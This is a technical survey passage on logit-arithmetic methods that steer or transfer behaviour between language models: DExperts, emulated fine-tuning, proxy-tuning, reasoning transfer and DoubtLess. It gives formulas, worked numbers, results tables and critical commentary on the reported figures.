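Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used the idea to stop GPT-2 from writing toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 online comments that at least half the raters had called toxic, and another on about 1.4 million comments that no rater had. They then added the difference between the two to the logits of GPT-2 Large:

s = s_large + w · (s_clean − s_toxic)

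The weight w was 2 for this task. The program first discarded every token outside the large model's nucleus (p = 0.9), which served the same purpose as the plausibility constraint.

The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic, according to an automatic classifier.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity under GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
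| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Minus the toxic model only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| Plus the difference between two GPT-2 Small models | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| Plus the difference between two GPT-2 Large models | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The second row is O'Brien and Lewis's formula with β = 2 and a toxic amateur. It works less well than the full method and makes the text less fluent. The toxic model has learned the style of online comments as well as their toxicity, and subtracting it penalizes both. When the clean model is also trained on comments, most of the shared style cancels out.

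The effect was larger when Liu and colleagues steered the mood of the text with models trained on film reviews. On prompts that GPT-2 Large always continued negatively, adding the difference between a positive and a negative model made 36% of continuations positive. Subtracting the negative model alone made only 4% positive. The smallest pair of models reached 32%, so a much smaller pair could produce most of the effect.

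### Adding what fine-tuning changed

Two later papers replaced the opposed pair with a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call the method emulated fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call it proxy-tuning. (Alisa Liu led this paper as well as the one from 2021.) Both use the same formula:

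s = s_large base + (s_small fine-tuned − s_small base)

In probabilities, this is

p ∝ p_large base × (p_small fine-tuned / p_small base)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only tokens X and Y can come next.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Small base model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Small fine-tuned model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ratio of fine-tuned to base | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Large base model times ratio | 0.24 | 0.64 |
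| Result, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Fine-tuning quadrupled the probability of Y relative to X in the small model, and the formula does the same in the large model.

A simpler way to combine models is to average the log-probabilities of the large base model and the small fine-tuned one. Here that gives a similar result, X 0.38 and Y 0.62. But the average doesn't use the small base model's probabilities, so it can't reflect how fine-tuning changed them. If the small base model had already given X 0.2 and Y 0.8, fine-tuning would have changed nothing, and the formula would leave the large model at 0.6 and 0.4. If the small base model had given X only 0.1, fine-tuning would have made X more likely, and the formula would raise X to 0.77. The average gives X 0.38 in all three cases.

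The formula can also be grouped as s_small fine-tuned + (s_large base − s_small base). The term in brackets is the contrast from contrastive decoding, added here to a third model, the small fine-tuned one. The same sum can therefore be read either as adding a small model's fine-tuning to a large model or as adding the benefit of larger scale to a small fine-tuned model.

Mitchell and colleagues justify the formula by treating fine-tuning as a search for responses that earn a high reward r, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If c is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives a response y to a prompt x the probability

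p_fine-tuned(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / c)

The difference between the fine-tuned and base models' log probabilities is the reward r divided by c, plus a constant for each prompt. At a single size, this equation always holds, because some reward fits any fine-tuned model, however it was trained. Adding a small model's difference to a large model's base log probabilities requires a further assumption, which may be false, that both sizes would have learned the same reward. The method also applies the formula one token at a time, because adding up the probabilities of every possible response is infeasible.

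### Separating pretraining scale from fine-tuning scale

A large chat model usually differs from a small one in two ways, because both its pretraining (the initial training on ordinary text) and its fine-tuning took place at a larger size. Emulated fine-tuning can vary one and hold the other fixed. Mitchell and colleagues compared four combinations:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Models used |
|---|---|---|
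| Small | Small | Small chat model |
| Large | Small | Large base model plus the small models' difference |
| Small | Large | Small base model plus the large models' difference |
| Large | Large | Large chat model |

The experiments used Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and the large base models had 65, 70 and 180 billion respectively. The largest chat model available for Llama 1 had only 33 billion. The prompts were 256 everyday requests to an assistant and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 checked the answers for factual errors and rated their helpfulness by estimating the chance that they would satisfy a critical user.

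Enlarging only the pretraining mostly improved factual accuracy, producing nearly 70% of the large chat model's gain over the small one. Enlarging only the fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. The paper gives the example of a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model would answer with a place, but not the right one, while the large base model can produce the right place but might give the year instead. The small models' difference shifts the answer toward places and away from years, and the large model supplies the correct city.

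GPT-4's judgments of factual accuracy are a weak point. On 100 answers, about half of which contained an error, GPT-4 and human checkers agreed only 61% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This suggests the human checkers were careless, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was accurate, since both could be wrong where they agreed.

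The changes at individual tokens also fit this explanation. At most positions, adding the large base model barely changed the small chat model's probabilities. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the few large changes was at the number.

Mitchell and colleagues also worried that the ratio between the large and small base models could promote absurd tokens, as it does in contrastive decoding without a constraint. They tried ignoring the ratio for tokens outside the small chat model's nucleus. Factual errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289 at p = 0.95 but rose to 0.352 at p = 0.9, so the filter made no clear difference. The filter is probably less necessary here than in contrastive decoding because the formula multiplies the ratio by the chat model's probability, which is tiny for an absurd token.

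### How much of the gap proxy-tuning closes

Liu and colleagues measured how close the method comes to real fine-tuning. The table shows their results for Llama 2, where they added the difference between 7-billion-parameter models to a 70-billion-parameter base model. The last two columns, calculated from the scores, show how much of the gap to the large fine-tuned model the method closes, measured first from the large base model and then from the small fine-tuned model.

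| Task | Small fine-tuned | Large base | Proxy-tuned | Large fine-tuned | Gap closed from large base | Gap closed from small fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| Toxic output (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | no gap |
| Misleading questions, written answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | no gap |
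| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| GSM8K, chat models | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| GSM8K, models trained on the task | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% | 49% |
| TriviaQA, models trained on the task | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 95% |
| Writing Python functions | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% | 9% |
| Python questions from Stack Overflow | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% | below 0 |

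The paper's headline figure is that proxy-tuning closes an average of 88% of the gap over the first five rows. This makes the method look better than it is, because the base model's scores are artificially low. The base model received the questions without worked examples and often failed to give a usable answer. In Shi and colleagues' tests, presumably with a more helpful prompt, the same base model solved 57.4% of GSM8K problems, well above the 32.0% that proxy-tuning with the chat models reached. Much of the small model's contribution is therefore to get the large model to answer the question.

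The last column is a stricter test, because anyone who has the small fine-tuned model could use it alone. By this measure, proxy-tuning achieves almost all of the possible gain on quiz questions, about half or less on mathematics and next to nothing on code. The quiz result agrees with the emulated fine-tuning results, since recalling facts depends mainly on pretraining. TriviaQA also has known answers, so the quiz result doesn't depend on an unreliable judge.

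Proxy-tuning failed most clearly on code, where with a 13-billion-parameter base model it did worse than the small code model on both tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining doesn't help a model already specialized in code. But scale does help with code, since the large model trained directly on code did far better than the small one (89.2 against 68.9). The small models' difference lacks whatever a large model learns from code that a small one can't.

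When writing answers to misleading questions, proxy-tuned models gave true answers more often than models with ordinary fine-tuning (92.3% against 85.8%) and informative answers slightly less often (92.8% against 93.8%). Liu and colleagues think that ordinary fine-tuning may damage some of a model's knowledge, and that proxy-tuning avoids this because it doesn't change the large model's weights. They also found that fine-tuning mostly affected how answers were set up. In solutions to mathematics problems, proxy-tuning raised the probability of chosen tokens by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the calculation is set up, and 0.056 to the right, where the result is given.

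The method can work even when the large model's owner keeps its weights private. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on news articles and used it to update GPT-3.5, which returned log-probabilities for only five tokens. That was enough for multiple-choice questions about recent events, where GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The small model alone scored 37.2%.

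Early versions required the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes. This allowed a pair of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion parameters each, one base and one fine-tuned, to steer Llama 3.1 8B. The combination consistently outperformed both the Llama base model and the small fine-tuned model.

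### Transferring reasoning

In 2025, researchers began to use the same sum to make large models write long, self-correcting solutions, as reasoning models do. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (*RAST*, 2025) tested it on Qwen2.5 models that others had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards solutions that reach the right answer. They hypothesized that this training changes small and large models in largely the same way. The table shows the percentage of problems the 32-billion-parameter base model solved when they added differences from models of various sizes.

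| Source of the difference | MATH500, combined | MATH500, small trained model alone | AIME 2024, combined | AIME 2024, small trained model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (32B base model) | 68.6 | | 3.3 | |
| 7B models | 79.0 | 76.3 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| 14B models | 80.7 | 78.2 | 18.3 | 14.4 |
| None (32B model after real training) | 81.3 | | 27.6 | |

On MATH500, the difference from 14-billion-parameter models recovered 95% of the improvement from real training, though the small trained model alone was already close. On the harder AIME problems, the combination beat the small trained models by only 1 to 4 points and stayed 9 to 11 points behind the trained 32B model. The difference from 1.5-billion-parameter models scored lower than the others on both tests (73.7 and 12.5), but that comparison is unfair because the prompt didn't match the one used to train the small model.

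Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, used models further apart in size. They added the difference between a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and its base to Qwen2.5-32B, which is 21 times as large. Across six tests in mathematics, science and programming, the average score rose from 35.0 to 42.5. The 32B version of the same reasoning model scored 60.2, so the method closed 30% of the gap. It beat both the large base model and the small reasoning model on every test, although its lead over the small one on AIME 2025 was only 0.4 points.

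Adding the difference from 7-billion-parameter models raised the large model's AIME 2024 score from 14.6 to 35.8, compared with 22.5 when the difference came from smaller models. The comparison doesn't include the 7B reasoning model's own score, so most of the improvement may come from that model.

The combined model still failed on some problems. In one geometry problem, it set up the equations correctly but missed the idea needed to solve them, then rederived the same condition for more than 1,000 tokens before guessing. In a game puzzle, it worked out that a position was winning but then listed it as losing, which hid the pattern it needed. Zhang and colleagues describe an impulse to keep reasoning that runs into the limits of the large model's knowledge. The small model had passed on the habit of checking and retrying, which isn't enough when the missing step is a new idea.

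*ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the method to models that reason about images and reports consistent gains in spatial and mathematical problems.

### Shortening reasoning without fine-tuning

DoubtLess uses a similar formula without fine-tuning. It takes the difference between how one small model responds when told to be brief and when told to double-check. Luo and Chen thus transfer the small model's response to an instruction, rather than the effect of training, to the large model. This made Qwen3-32B's reasoning 31% shorter.

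The two sets of predictions mostly agree while the large model is working towards an answer. On AIME 2025 problems, they diverged seven times as much after the correct answer had appeared, when one instruction favors stopping and the other favors checking again. Words such as "But" and "However" then become less likely.

A control experiment shows that it matters which tokens the small model's differences favor. Luo and Chen kept the sizes of all the adjustments but assigned them at random among the large model's likely tokens. The length of the reasoning changed by only 1%. Reversing the sign of the difference made the reasoning 26% longer on AIME 2025.

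### Do small and large models change alike?

All these methods assume that a change seen in a small model would also work in a large one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) offers some general support for this, finding that small models' losses on a test often track those of much larger models closely, even when the small models do no better than chance. A small model can therefore show how a large one will respond even when it lacks the ability itself. But a correlation between losses doesn't guarantee that each token's logit changes by the same amount in both models.

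Ouyang and colleagues took 50 solutions by the trained 32B model and checked how often the base model's top choice matched the next token. It matched at 95.2% of positions, so reinforcement learning had changed few choices. Adding the small models' difference raised the figure to 96.4%, removing only about a quarter of the mismatches. Some of the rest may be harmless differences in wording. They also found that the method recovered more of the improvement when the logit changes at two sizes pointed in more similar directions. That supports the explanation, but it also means that the changes are not the same at every size.

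Differences taken from models of different sizes can vary in strength as well as direction. When Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-4B replaced Qwen3-0.6B in DoubtLess, with the multiplier still at 5, the method removed close to 60% of the reasoning on AIME 2025 and accuracy fell. When the difference came from Qwen3-32B itself, a multiplier of 1 removed 26%, nearly as much as the 29% removed using Qwen3-0.6B at 5. The larger models evidently respond more strongly to the two instructions, so a multiplier that suits one size can be far too high for another.

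The assumption should fail most clearly when the right behavior depends on what a model knows. Suppose fine-tuning teaches models to decline questions they can't answer, and a small model doesn't know the answer to some question. Fine-tuning might raise its probability of starting with "Sorry" from, for example, 0.1 to 0.6. If the large base model also begins at 0.1, the formula raises its probability to 0.6 too, even if the large model knows the answer. Fine-tuning the large model directly would have taught it to answer. Liu and colleagues may have seen a similar effect when they varied the weight on the difference. Answers to misleading questions became more truthful as the weight rose to 2, but they were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because a higher weight made the model decline more often.

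One remedy is to train the small model on comparisons between its own solutions and the large model's. Zhang and colleagues collected mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, then trained the small model to prefer the correct solution, whichever model had written it. The average over the six tests rose from 42.5 to 43.5, but the programming score fell from 54.1 to 52.4, probably because all the training problems were mathematical.

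*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) includes the large model's scores, or estimates of them, in the small model's training. The small model can then learn the correction the combination needs instead of the one that would suit a small model alone. The paper recommends giving the large model's contribution the same weight in training as in use, and warns that too high a weight makes the small model learn the large one's noise.
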